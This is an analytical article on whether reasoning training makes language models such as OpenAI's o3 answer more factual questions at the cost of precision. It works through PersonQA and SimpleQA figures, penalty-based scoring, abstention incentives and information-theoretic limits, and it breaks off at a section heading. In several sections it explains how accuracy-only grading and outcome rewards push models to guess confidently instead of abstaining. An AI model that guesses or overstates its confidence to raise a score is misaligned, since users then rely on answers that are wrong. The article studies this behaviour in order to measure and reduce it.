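# Does reasoning training trade factual precision for recall in language models?

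## What was observed in OpenAI's o3, and how to measure it

A large language model writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. When asked for a fact, it may give the right one, give a wrong one just as confidently, or decline to answer. Researchers call the confident wrong answer a hallucination. Since late 2024, developers have released reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer and do much better at mathematics and programming as a result. It is less clear how the same training affects plain factual answers. The question is usually framed in terms of precision and recall, which come from information retrieval. Precision is the share of a system's results that are right, and recall is the share of all the right items that it returns. A model that attempts more questions could gain recall and lose precision.

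OpenAI's reasoning model o3, released in April 2025 with the smaller o4-mini, seemed to trade factual precision for recall. The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (OpenAI, 2025), which reports the company's safety tests, compares the two models with o1, an earlier reasoning model, on two sets of factual questions, SimpleQA and PersonQA. On PersonQA, o3 had an accuracy of 59%, up from 47% for o1, and a hallucination rate of 33%, up from 16%. According to OpenAI, o3 "tends to make more claims overall", and so makes more accurate claims and more inaccurate ones. The company considered the effect minor on SimpleQA and more pronounced on PersonQA, and wrote that the cause needed more research.

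Techzine's *New OpenAI models hallucinate more often than their predecessors* reported that o3 hallucinated about twice as often as o1, which is correct as a ratio (33 to 16). Willison (2025), in a link-blog entry of 21 April, quoted a version of the passage that named only PersonQA, so OpenAI seems to have added SimpleQA later.

OpenAI's sentence about "more claims" describes the table more than it explains it. A model can make more claims because it guesses more readily or because it can access facts it couldn't before. These two causes would call for different remedies.

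### Reasoning training

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text and gains most of its factual knowledge. Post-training then shapes how it responds. Reasoning training is post-training that teaches a model to write a long chain of thought before answering. It uses fine-tuning on worked examples, reinforcement learning (which rewards the model for attempts that succeed), or both.

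OpenAI discloses little about its training method beyond "large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought". The Chinese company DeepSeek-AI described its own method in much more detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its researchers gave a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, problems in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a program can check. The model wrote 16 responses to each problem. A response earned one reward if its final answer was right and another if it placed its reasoning between the required markers. The training algorithm subtracted the group's average reward from each response's reward, divided the result by the group's standard deviation, and made responses with above-average rewards more likely in future. Nobody graded the reasoning itself. A reward that depends only on whether the final answer is right is called an outcome reward.

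During this training, the model's chains of thought grew on their own to hundreds and then thousands of tokens (word fragments), and its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, produced text that was hard to read and mixed languages. The team therefore trained the released model, DeepSeek-R1, in four stages: fine-tuning on thousands of example chains of thought written in a conversational style, reinforcement learning, more fine-tuning that included non-reasoning tasks such as writing, and a second round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness.

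Rewards for correct sums and working code do not teach a model facts such as who won a prize in 2010. They may still change how the model behaves when it is uncertain, because a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero for accuracy, while a guess sometimes scores higher.

### SimpleQA and PersonQA

SimpleQA is the better documented test. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced it as a set of 4,326 short questions, each with a single undisputed answer that does not change over time. One question is who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). A question could enter the set only if two people independently arrived at the same answer. A third person's check of 1,000 questions suggested that about 3% of the set is faulty.

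To make SimpleQA hard, its question writers kept a question only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, got it wrong. Error rates on SimpleQA are therefore a poor guide to how often a model errs in ordinary use, but they are useful for comparing models.

A second language model sorts each response into "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted". The rule for hedged answers is strict. One question asks which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina in the 2022 World Cup, and the answer is Wout Weghorst. A response that names Weghorst but adds that van Dijk may have scored too counts as incorrect. Telling the user to look it up counts as not attempted.

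OpenAI has published much less about PersonQA. Its system cards describe a dataset of questions and publicly available facts about people, but do not give the number of questions, sample items or the instructions that models receive about abstaining. The later *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that OpenAI ran both tests without letting the models browse the internet. This makes the tests closed-book, meaning that the models can use only what they learned in training.

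### The measures, worked on PersonQA

Here, *c* is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, *w* is the share it answers wrongly, and *u* is the share it abstains from answering. The three add up to 100%. If OpenAI's two published rates are *c* and *w* (evidence below), the rest can be calculated from them.

| Measure on PersonQA | Formula | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
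| Accuracy | c | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| Error share | w | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| Abstentions | u = 1 − c − w | 37% | 8% | 16% |
| Attempt rate | c + w | 63% | 92% | 84% |
| Precision | c / (c + w) | 75% | 64% | 43% |
| Conditional hallucination rate | w / (1 − c) | 30% | 80% | 75% |

Accuracy serves as recall here, because every question has one right answer and the model either produces it or does not. OpenAI and several others call the error share the hallucination rate. Precision excludes abstentions, and Wei and colleagues call it "correct given attempted".

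Between o1 and o3, the attempt rate rose by 29 points, made up of 12 points of correct answers and 17 points of wrong ones. The marginal accuracy, meaning the extra correct answers divided by the extra attempts, is 12/29, or about 41%. (OpenAI rounds to whole percentages, so the true figure could be anywhere from 38% to 45%.) The additional answers were much less accurate than o1's, which were right 75% of the time, and they lowered overall precision to 64%. They were still far better than random guesses would be on questions about particular people.

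Whether o3 did better than o1 depends on how heavily the score penalises wrong answers. Wei and colleagues suggest giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −*p* for a wrong answer, where the user chooses *p*. At *p* = 1, o1 gets 31 points per hundred questions and o3 gets 26. The two models score the same when *p* is about 0.7, and o3 scores higher when *p* is below that. The F-score, a common compromise that takes the harmonic mean of accuracy and precision, also favours o3, by 61 to 58.

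The measure in the last row of the table and the error share are both commonly called the hallucination rate. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 6,000 questions from the firm Artificial Analysis, defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all questions that the model did not get right, including those it answered partially correctly. This conditional rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it lacks the right one. It is 80% for o3 and 30% for o1, a larger increase than in the error share, which doubled. The conditional rate can rise even when precision improves. For example, if a model gets 40% of questions right, gets 30% wrong and abstains on 30%, and its successor gets 60% right, gets 28% wrong and abstains on 12%, precision rises from 57% to 68%. The conditional rate also rises, from 50% to 70%, because the successor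 abstains on a smaller share of the questions it does not know.

One simple explanation for the o3 figures is that the model has a lower answering threshold, the confidence level above which it answers rather than abstains. How well any threshold works depends on calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Wei and colleagues measured calibration on SimpleQA in two ways. When they asked models to state their confidence as a percentage, the models consistently overstated it. They also asked each question 100 times and checked whether more frequent answers were more often correct. On that second test, o1-preview, an early version of o1, was the best calibrated of the models, with answer frequencies roughly equal to its accuracy. At least one early reasoning model therefore had some usable signal of confidence. Nobody has published the same calibration curves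 for o3 on PersonQA, so the threshold explanation remains a plausible guess.

### SimpleQA and o4-mini

On SimpleQA, o1 scored 47% correct and 44% wrong, and o3 scored 49% and 51%. The attempt rate rose from 91% to 100%, allowing for rounding, so o3 almost never abstained, and precision fell from 52% to 49%. Correct answers rose by two points and wrong answers by seven, which gives the extra attempts a marginal accuracy of about 22%. Because these differences are small, rounding in the scores means the figure could be as low as 11% or as high as 33%.

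The direction matches PersonQA, but o1 already attempted nine questions in ten, so o3 could not attempt many more. With 4,326 questions, the difference between two models has a margin of error of roughly two points either way, if the runs are treated as independent. The gain in accuracy is about that size, so it could be due to chance, but the rise in wrong answers is well outside the margin. SimpleQA therefore provides strong evidence that o3 answered more questions than o1, but only weak evidence that it recalled more.

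o4-mini fits the pattern of a trade even less. Compared with o1 on PersonQA, it attempted 21 points more of the questions and got 11 points fewer right and 32 points more wrong. It gave up precision and received no recall in return. On SimpleQA it managed 20% correct and 79% wrong, again worse than o1 on both counts. OpenAI attributes this to size, since smaller models hold less knowledge of the world and hallucinate more. That is reasonable, though size by itself explains the missing correct answers better than it explains why the model attempted so many questions that it could not answer. Press reports that put o3 and o4-mini together as two models that hallucinate more were right about the error share, but only o3 bought anything with its errors.

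### How firm the numbers are

OpenAI does not fully define its rates in the April card. It describes accuracy as "did the model answer the question correctly" and the hallucination rate as how often the model hallucinated, but it also says that both datasets measure accuracy "for attempted answers" or "on attempted answers". The two rates can't both be shares of attempted answers, because they would then add up to 100%, and for o1 on PersonQA they add up to 63%.

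For SimpleQA, there is better evidence that the hallucination rate is the share of all questions answered incorrectly. Wei and colleagues report that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without reasoning training, answered 38.2% of all questions correctly and 60.8% incorrectly. The *OpenAI o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 2024) gives the same model an accuracy of 0.38 and a hallucination rate of 0.61. OpenAI's gpt-oss card defines the hallucination rate as whether the model answered the question incorrectly. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) splits o4-mini's SimpleQA responses into 24% accurate, 75% wrong and 1% abstentions, and equates the error rate with the rate of hallucination. It is a fairly safe inference that the PersonQA columns can be read the same way.

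A bigger worry is that the figures for a single model move from one publication to the next.

| PersonQA figures by date | Correct | Wrong | Attempted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, December 2024 | 50% | 30% | 80% | 63% |
| o1, December 2024 | 55% | 20% | 75% | 73% |
| o1, April 2025 | 47% | 16% | 63% | 75% |
| o3, April 2025 | 59% | 33% | 92% | 64% |
| o4-mini, April 2025 | 36% | 48% | 84% | 43% |
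| o4-mini, August 2025 | 36% | 36% | 72% | 50% |

OpenAI notes in the April card that its comparison values come from the latest versions of live models and may vary slightly from those at launch. For o1, accuracy was eight points higher at launch. Compared with that version, o3 attempted 17 percentage points more of the questions, with correct answers up 4 points and wrong answers up 13, for a marginal accuracy of about 24%. The trade looks worse against this baseline because most of the gain in recall disappears while the loss of precision remains.

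Between April and August, o4-mini's accuracy did not change, but its error share fell by 12 points. It is unknown whether OpenAI changed the model, the instructions or the grading. Even on the August figures, o4-mini is worse than o1 on both measures. But a 12-point shift with no new model release and no stated reason is worryingly close to the 17-point gap between o3 and o1.

SimpleQA has a similar but smaller discrepancy. In *simple-evals*, a public collection of test code and results, OpenAI lists o1 at 42.6% accuracy, while both system cards report 47%. It lists o3 at 49.4% with tools switched off, in line with the card. By those figures, o3 gained nearly seven points of accuracy over o1 instead of two. OpenAI also lists o3 at 49.4% on its low reasoning setting and 48.6% on its high one, so letting o3 reason more when answering did not add to its lead over o1.

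Even if the totals were perfectly stable, they would not show what happened on individual questions. The marginal accuracy of 41% describes the newly attempted PersonQA questions only if o3 did exactly as well as o1 on the questions o1 had already attempted. If o3 instead lost seven points' worth of o1's correct answers and corrected none of its mistakes, it must have got 19 of the 29 new points right, or 66%, to reach 59% overall. It would then have lost access to some facts but made very good use of its extra attempts. If o3 kept all of o1's correct answers and corrected six points' worth of its errors, only 6 of the 29 new points were right, or about 21%. That would mean o3 gained facts but guessed badly. Both scenarios produce 59% correct and 33% wrong, and distinguishing them requires question-by-question results, which OpenAI has not released.

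Finally, o1 and o3 differ in more than reasoning training. *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a further order of magnitude in both training compute and reasoning at the time of use, reinforcement learning on when and how to use tools such as web search, and completely rebuilt safety training data. Any of these might alter how readily a model answers. A model that has learned to look things up may behave oddly when tested without web search. And because o1 is also a reasoning model, the comparison can at best show the effect of more reasoning training versus less.

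The step from GPT-4o to o1 is closer to a comparison of models without and with reasoning training, though the two also differ in other ways, and the results went in the opposite direction. On PersonQA, accuracy rose from 50% to 55% and the error share fell from 30% to 20%. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose from 38% to 47% and the error share fell from 61% to 44%. Both times the reasoning model attempted fewer questions but got more right. Among the small models of that generation, o1-mini answered 20% of PersonQA correctly against 28% for GPT-4o-mini, with an error share of 27% against 52%. It had lower recall but higher precision, the reverse of the change seen in o3 a few months later. These pairs suggest that reasoning training does not push every model toward making more claims.

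### Counting claims in long answers

Each attempt at a one-line question counts as one claim, but most of what people ask a chatbot calls for paragraphs, which can hold dozens of claims, some true and some false. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) breaks biographies into atomic facts, short statements with one piece of information each, and checks every one against Wikipedia. Biographies by ChatGPT contained about 35 such facts on average, and Wikipedia supported 58% of them. Precision was lower in the later parts of an answer, so a model will tend to add errors faster as it keeps writing. The score doesn't measure recall, and Min and colleagues point out that a model that abstains often or writes fewer facts may score higher.

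*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) refined the procedure for text that mixes facts with advice, opinion or metaphor. A language model reads the answer sentence by sentence, with the neighbouring sentences for context, and extracts only checkable claims, such as that Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California. Each claim becomes a Google query. Another model then reads up to ten search results and decides whether they support every part of the claim. Precision is the number of supported claims divided by the number extracted.

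Human annotators checked 320 claims against the search results and found support for 55%, a contradiction for under 3%, and no conclusive evidence for the other 42%. The method counts both of the last two groups as unsupported. A hallucination rate for long answers therefore includes many claims that nobody has shown to be false, so it can't be meaningfully compared with an error share from SimpleQA.

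Recall is harder to measure because nobody can list every fact that a good answer might contain. Song and colleagues instead set a quota, *K*, equal to the median number of claims across the models being compared, and an answer with at least *K* supported claims gets full recall. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the same scheme but counts only supported claims when taking the median. In both versions, recall depends on which models are compared and ignores supported claims beyond *K*. If *K* is 20, an answer with 18 supported claims out of 20 has 90% precision and 90% recall, while an answer with 30 out of 40 has 75% precision and 100% recall. The second answer's recall is only ten points higher, although it contains two-thirds more supported claims.

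In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) instead report the number of supported claims, which they call the detail level. Unlike length, it doesn't increase when a model adds false claims. But a model can still inflate it with claims that are true and irrelevant. In an early experiment, their model was asked who Leon Wildes is. It replied that he is an immigration attorney, then gave many correct facts about immigration law. The answer had high precision and a high detail level, though almost none of it was about Wildes.

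## Why answering more can lower precision: the theoretical argument

Precision is an average, so the effect of answering more depends on how good the additional answers are. Suppose a model attempts a share *a* of all questions with precision *P*. Its successor attempts a further share *d*, and the marginal accuracy of those extra attempts is *m*. The successor's precision is then

P′ = (aP + dm) / (a + d)

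This is a weighted average of *P* and *m*, so precision falls exactly when *m* is below *P*. Accuracy changes by *dm*, so it rises whenever *m* is above zero. When *m* is between zero and *P*, the model therefore gains recall and loses precision. From o1 to o3 on PersonQA, *m* was about 41% and o1's precision was 75%, so precision had to fall. The same arithmetic applies to long answers, with claims in place of questions.

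The condition is purely arithmetic and does not identify a cause. Marginal accuracy is a net figure, so it exceeds 100% if the successor corrects enough old mistakes, and it can also be negative. From o1 to o4-mini on PersonQA, *m* was about −52%, and the formula still gives the right precision for o4-mini.

### Lowering the answering threshold

If the cause is a lower answering threshold, there is good reason to expect *m* to be below *P*. A model that answers only when it is confident has already answered the questions it is most sure of, so lowering the threshold adds questions it is less sure of. Suppose a calibrated model lowers its threshold from 60% to 40%. It will get between 40% and 60% of the newly answered questions right, whereas each of its earlier answers had at least a 60% chance of being right.

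This requires only that higher confidence goes with higher accuracy, not that calibration is perfect. Wei and colleagues found that pattern in all the models whose repeated answers they compared on SimpleQA.

The table below shows results for a hypothetical, perfectly calibrated model on a test of 100 questions. The model has 90% confidence in its answers to 20 questions, 70% in the next 20, and 50%, 30% and 10% in the remaining three groups of 20. Only the threshold changes from row to row. The scores use Wei and colleagues' penalty scheme, in which a wrong answer loses *k* points.

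| Lowest confidence at which the model answers | Correct | Wrong | Precision | Score, k = 0 | Score, k = 1 | Score, k = 3 | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18 | 2 | 90% | 18 | 16 | 12 | 30.0% |
| 70% | 32 | 8 | 80% | 32 | 24 | 8 | 45.7% |
| 50% | 42 | 18 | 70% | 42 | 24 | −12 | 52.5% |
| 30% | 48 | 32 | 60% | 48 | 16 | −48 | 53.3% |
| 10% | 50 | 50 | 50% | 50 | 0 | −100 | 50.0% |

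Correct answers rise from 18 to 50 although the model learns nothing, and precision falls from 90% to 50%. Someone who saw only the accuracy column might conclude that the model had learned a lot.

### The scoring argument

The best row in the table depends on *k*. If a model's answer has probability *q* of being right, answering has an expected score of *q* − *k*(1 − *q*). Abstaining scores zero. Answering is therefore worthwhile only when

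q > k / (1 + k)

A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, a penalty of 3 gives 75%, and a penalty of 9 gives 90%. With no penalty the threshold is zero, so any guess that might be right is worth making. Someone who has no idea when a stranger's birthday is should still name a date, because a guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right and not answering has no chance.

The zero-penalty case is central to *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the September 2025 preprint behind OpenAI's article of the same name. Adam Kalai and three co-authors from OpenAI and Georgia Tech prove that if grading gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the answer. They rightly call the proof trivial. Their more substantial claim is that the field mostly grades this way. Of ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine used right-or-wrong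 grading and gave no credit for "I don't know". On the tenth, WildBench, a language model rates answers from 1 to 10, and "I don't know" may still score below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, restate the penalty as a payment for abstaining. A test that gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and *k*/(1 + *k*) for an abstention creates the same incentives as a penalty of *k*. With a penalty of 3, for instance, the equivalent payment is 0.75 points. (The preprint gives a penalty of 2 for a 75% threshold, which must be a slip, since its own formula gives 3.)

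The same reasoning applies to rewards in reinforcement learning. The method DeepSeek-AI used for R1 compares each response with the average of its group. Suppose a group contains 16 responses to a factual question, scored with an outcome reward. If one is a lucky guess and the other 15 are abstentions, the guess scores above average and becomes more likely, while the abstentions become less likely. If 15 are wrong guesses and one is an abstention, all 16 score zero and the model learns nothing from them. An abstention therefore never scores higher than a guess, and it scores lower when the guess is right. Rewarding abstentions changes this, and *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the size of that reward directly controls the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers.

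Scoring could shape a model through developers' choices as well as through rewards. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers choose data, architectures and algorithms by their benchmark scores, so a model that guesses tends to look better than one that abstains. In their example, OpenAI's o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, even though it answers almost every question and gets over three-quarters of those answers wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it abstains. OpenAI points out that some questions have no available answer, however large the model or however well it searches and reasons, so better models won't remove the incentive to guess.

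### Limits of the scoring argument

The mathematics is sound, but it does not explain why reasoning training in particular would make models guess more. Wei and colleagues found that GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which had no reasoning training, each abstained on only about 1% of SimpleQA questions. The early reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini abstained on 9% and 29%. If accuracy-based scoring caused the guessing, most of its effect was already present before reasoning training, and the first reasoning models guessed less. Explaining o3 as well requires another assumption, such as that o3 had more training on rewards that gave nothing for abstaining. That is plausible, but OpenAI has not disclosed those rewards.

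The argument also assumes that a model knows how likely it is to be right. Kalai and colleagues tested four reasoning models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) on SimpleQA and stated the scoring rule in each question. The models abstained more as the stated confidence threshold rose, so instructions do affect their willingness to answer. But at penalties of 3 and 9 for a wrong answer, all four scored below zero, which is worse than never answering. A score below zero at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of a model's answers were correct, although the rule made answering worthwhile only above 75% confidence. The models were clearly overconfident, at least on questions that Wei and colleagues had selected for being hard.

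*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that a wrong answer need not come from a random guess, and that a confident answer need not be right. For example, a model may have learned a popular misconception from its training text and repeat it with full confidence. Raising the confidence threshold for answering removes hesitant errors, but no threshold would remove errors like this one. An increase in wrong answers therefore does not prove that the model is guessing more.

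### o1 and o3 under different penalties

On PersonQA, o1 scores 47 − 16*k* and o3 scores 59 − 33*k*, where *k* is the penalty. They tie when *k* is 12/17, or about 0.71, and o3 scores higher only when *k* is lower.

Substituting the break-even penalty of 12/17 for *k* in *k*/(1 + *k*) gives 12/29, the same 41% marginal accuracy as before. In general, extra attempts raise the score exactly when their marginal accuracy is above *k*/(1 + *k*), and they raise precision exactly when it is above the old precision. With a penalty of 0.5, more than a third of the extra attempts must be right to raise the score, so o3's additional answers, at 41%, improve its score even though they reduce its precision.

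Because the published rates are rounded, the break-even penalty of 0.71 could be anywhere from about 0.61 to 0.81. It drops to 0.31 against the version of o1 that OpenAI tested at launch, and it is about 0.29 on SimpleQA. In all three comparisons, o1 is the better choice for a user who considers a wrong answer as bad as a right answer is good.

As Kalai and colleagues observe, OpenAI's published guidance for its models ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, without giving numbers. Any penalty above zero for a wrong answer fits that ranking. o3 wins at some of these penalties and loses at others, so the guidance doesn't determine which model is better. Neither model is good enough for high-stakes uses. At a penalty of 9, both score far below zero on PersonQA, and a user would be better off with a system that always abstained.

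The F-score favours o3 on PersonQA, while a score with a penalty of 1 favours o1. The reason becomes clear once the F-score is written in terms of accuracy *c* and attempt rate *a*:

F = 2c / (1 + a)

Each extra attempt adds 1 to the F-score's denominator and, on average, 2*m* to its numerator, where *m* is the accuracy of the extra answers. Extra attempts therefore raise the F-score whenever *m* is above F/2. For o1, F/2 is 29%, so extra answers that are right 41% of the time raise the score. They would lower a score that gives one point for a correct answer and deducts one for a wrong answer, because that rule requires *m* to be above 50%. Near o1's F-score, the metric behaves as if a wrong answer deducted only about 0.4 points.

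When Wei and colleagues proposed the F-score for SimpleQA, they acknowledged that a model scoring below 50% always gains by guessing when it is at least 50% sure. The loophole is wider than that, because the break-even confidence is F/2, which can never exceed 50% and is much lower for weak models. A model with an F-score of 30% gains from any guess with more than a 15% chance of being right. The invented model in the table has its best F-score when it answers every question on which it is at least 30% confident, and it then gets two in five of its attempts wrong.

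No formula can show which model is better in general. In their preprint, Kalai and his co-authors point out that a test that does not state its threshold creates an inherent trade-off, so no single model is best unless it is always right. If the test states its threshold, one model could be best at every setting by guessing when told to guess and abstaining when told to be careful. On that view, a model's default willingness to answer matters less than whether users can change it.

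### Whether more thinking can supply missing facts

In the argument so far, a model's knowledge is fixed. But a reasoning model might also use its chain of thought to find answers it would otherwise lack. This clearly happens in mathematics, where a model can derive a result it has never seen, but the answers to many factual questions can't be derived.

The preprint calls such cases arbitrary facts. Each question has one correct answer among several possible ones, and neither the question nor other facts make the correct one more likely. Birthdays are the standard example, since knowing a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help predict the next person's. Kalai and his co-authors prove that after pretraining, a calibrated model's error rate on such facts will be at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only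 once, the model should be wrong on at least 20% of birthday questions. The proof builds on Alan Turing's idea that the share of items seen once in a sample is a good estimate of how much remains unseen. Post-training can teach the model to abstain on those questions, which avoids the errors but doesn't teach it the missing facts.

Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, use the same idea to ask what extra computation can achieve. They consider a trained model that no longer changes and has no search engine or other outside source. A procedure may query the model any number of times, choosing each query based on earlier replies, and then turn the whole transcript into a final answer. This covers both a long chain of thought and a vote among many separate attempts.

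Call the true answer *A*, the trained model *M*, the transcript *T* and the final response *R*. The mutual information between two things, written *I*, measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Zhao and colleagues show that

I(A; R) ≤ I(A; T) ≤ I(A; M)

The proof follows the transcript one step at a time. Each query depends only on the question and the earlier replies, and each reply depends only on the query and the model. The true answer can therefore influence the transcript only through what the model already contains. So the transcript can't hold more information about the answer than the model does, and the final response can't hold more than the transcript. This applies the data-processing inequality, the standard result that processing a signal never adds information about its source.

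A second standard result, Fano's inequality, turns this into a limit on accuracy. If there are *n* equally likely answers and information is measured in bits, then

accuracy ≤ (I(A; M) + 1) / log₂ n

For a birthday, log₂ 365 is about 8.5, so the success rate of a model with no information about the date has a ceiling of 1/8.5, or about 12%. More thinking cannot raise that ceiling. The bound is loose, since a blind guess is right only 0.3% of the time. It also falls slowly as the number of possible answers grows, and is still 5% for a million candidates.

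The bound has a direct consequence for wrong answers. An attempted answer is either right or wrong, so the error share is the attempt rate minus accuracy, and it must be at least

attempt rate − (I(A; M) + 1) / log₂ n

Suppose a model has no information about any of the birthdays it is asked for. If longer thinking leads it to attempt 90% of the questions instead of 40%, the guaranteed minimum of wrong answers rises from 28% to 78%. Zhao and colleagues say the theory does not predict such a rise in attempts, but their experiments found that longer thinking often makes models answer more.

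### What the bound leaves open

The bound is strict only for facts that can't be guessed from other information. When some answers are much more likely than others, a model can do well by naming the most probable one. For example, it could often give the right nationality for someone with a Finnish name without knowing anything about the person. Zhao and colleagues extend the bound to such cases, where it weakens as the answer becomes easier to guess. If o3's extra answers on PersonQA were right 41% of the time, which is too often for blind guesses at arbitrary facts, then either o3 had some information about those people or the questions allowed good guesses. It is hard to tell which without sample questions from PersonQA.

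A more important gap for comparing o1 with o3 is that the theorem concerns a fixed model that thinks for longer, whereas reasoning training changes the model. Part of the argument still applies, because if facts are independent of each other, training on mathematics problems can't teach a model who won an obscure prize. But developers may include factual material in post-training, and rewarding correct factual answers also gives the model information about which of its guesses was right. The bound makes it unlikely that reinforcement learning on mathematics and code alone would add facts, but it doesn't rule out that a developer's full training process does.

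The theorem leaves the most room for reasoning to help when a model contains a fact but fails to produce it. *I*(*A*; *M*) measures all the information about the answer that the model contains, including information that is hard to extract. A quick answer may use only a small part of it. Zhao and colleagues call a question compute-limited if the model has the information but fails to extract it, and information-limited if the information is weak or absent. One of their test questions asks which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Pablo Picasso died. A model might know the year of Picasso's death and the date of every album but still fail to connect them in a single step. Writing out the year first would help, without contradicting the theorem.

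Even a question with a single step can be compute-limited. GPT-5's accuracy on SimpleQA roughly doubled, from 20% to 41%, when Zhao and colleagues raised its thinking from minimal to low, so the quick answers must have missed facts that the model held. Nobody can directly measure how much information a real model has about a particular fact. Zhao and colleagues instead infer that the information was probably there if thinking helps, and may have been missing if it doesn't. The theory can therefore explain both success and failure, but it gives little guidance on which to expect from a new model. Its ceiling on accuracy is also of little practical use until someone finds out how far below it models usually perform.

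### Four patterns in the results

Looking at the changes in correct and wrong answers together gives a first indication of what has changed in a model. OpenAI's PersonQA figures include an example of each pattern.

| Possible explanation | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Example on PersonQA, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower answering threshold | Rise | Rise | o1 to o3: +12 correct, +17 wrong |
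| Lost knowledge | Fall | Rise | o1 to o4-mini: −11 correct, +32 wrong |
| Better recall | Rise | Hold or fall | GPT-4o to o1 at launch: +5 correct, −10 wrong |
| Better calibration | Hold | Fall | o4-mini, April to August: no change in correct, −12 wrong |

A lower threshold for answering turns some abstentions into correct answers and others into errors, so both counts rise. If a model loses access to facts but remains as willing to answer, some of its correct answers become errors. If it gains access to facts, some errors and abstentions become correct answers. If it gets better at recognising its own mistakes, it abstains on questions it used to get wrong and still answers the ones it gets right.

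The last pattern requires a little more than calibration in the strict sense. To reduce errors without losing correct answers, a model must get better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model overstates its confidence by the same amount on every question and then learns to correct for this. Its calibration improves, but it still ranks its answers in the same order. At a fixed threshold it will abstain more and lose some correct answers along with the wrong ones, just as if the threshold had risen. OpenAI's small models show this kind of result. From GPT-4o-mini to o1-mini, correct answers on PersonQA fell by 8 points and wrong answers by 25.

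Different causes can produce the same pattern. o4-mini is smaller than o1 and probably never had the facts it appears to have lost. A model that recalls more facts and also lowers its threshold for answering will show a rise in both columns, as will one that only lowers its threshold. o3's result therefore fits the threshold explanation but doesn't rule out a real gain in recall.

A better test is to compare models at the same attempt rate. If o1 were pushed to answer 92% of PersonQA and also got 59% of all the questions right, a lower threshold for answering would be enough to explain the difference between the models' totals. If o1 did worse, o3 would have an advantage in recall. Forcing both models to answer every question would also work, because it removes the effect of the threshold. Based on the published figures, o3's accuracy would then be between 59% and 67%, and o1's between 47%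 and 84%. These ranges overlap, so they don't establish which model knows more. OpenAI has not published the results of either test.

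## Experiments that vary how long a model thinks

The comparison of o1 with o3 changes the model, its training and its thinking time at once. A cleaner experiment, called test-time scaling, varies only how long one trained model thinks before answering. Reasoning training makes chains of thought longer, and these experiments can show whether the extra length is enough to make a model answer more questions. They can't show what reasoning training itself does, because the model stays the same.

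Much of the evidence comes from Zhao and colleagues, who also proved the limit on what a fixed model can gain from extra computation. The first version of their paper, from September 2025, covered 12 models and two benchmarks. The revised version covers 14 models and three benchmarks, all closed-book. It uses 800 questions from SimpleQA, 600 from FACTS Parametric, and all 824 from FRAMES. FACTS Parametric questions resemble search queries ("highest hockey stadium in india"), and FRAMES questions often require a model to link several facts.

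They lengthened the thinking in three ways:

- **Effort settings.** Six models, including GPT-5, o3-mini and gpt-oss-20b, have a switch for low or high reasoning effort, and most also have a medium setting.
- **Thinking budgets.** Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 accept a limit on the number of thinking tokens. The limits ran from 256 to 2,048 tokens for Gemini and from 1,024 to 4,096 for Claude.
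- **Budget forcing.** The other five models, from the open Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill families, have neither control. The experimenters appended the word "Wait" up to 12 times, so that the model kept thinking.

These methods are not equivalent, because a tight budget can cut off a model's reasoning before it finishes, and adding "Wait" may signal that the answer so far is wrong. Most of the models were also instructed to answer only when sure and otherwise to say "I don't know".

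### Flat accuracy, more errors

Longer thinking barely changed accuracy for most models. On SimpleQA, it raised the error share by about 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, over 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b. With 800 questions, chance could explain a difference of up to about five points between two runs, so all four increases are probably real. The pattern was similar on SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up set of 1,000 questions, where GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash made more errors as they thought longer.

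At low effort, GPT-5 answered 41.4% of the SimpleQA questions correctly and 14.9% wrongly, a precision of 74%. Nine more points of errors would reduce precision to about 64%, even if accuracy rose by a point or two. With a two-point rise, only about 18% of GPT-5's extra answers (2 of 11 points) would be correct, compared with about 41% of o3's extra answers on PersonQA. GPT-5 therefore gained very little recall as it lost precision, and most of the other models gained almost none.

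The increase in errors does not show up in the F-score. GPT-5's F-score on SimpleQA stayed at around 52% while its reasoning tokens increased tenfold, because a small gain in accuracy offset the additional errors.

### Where the new errors came from

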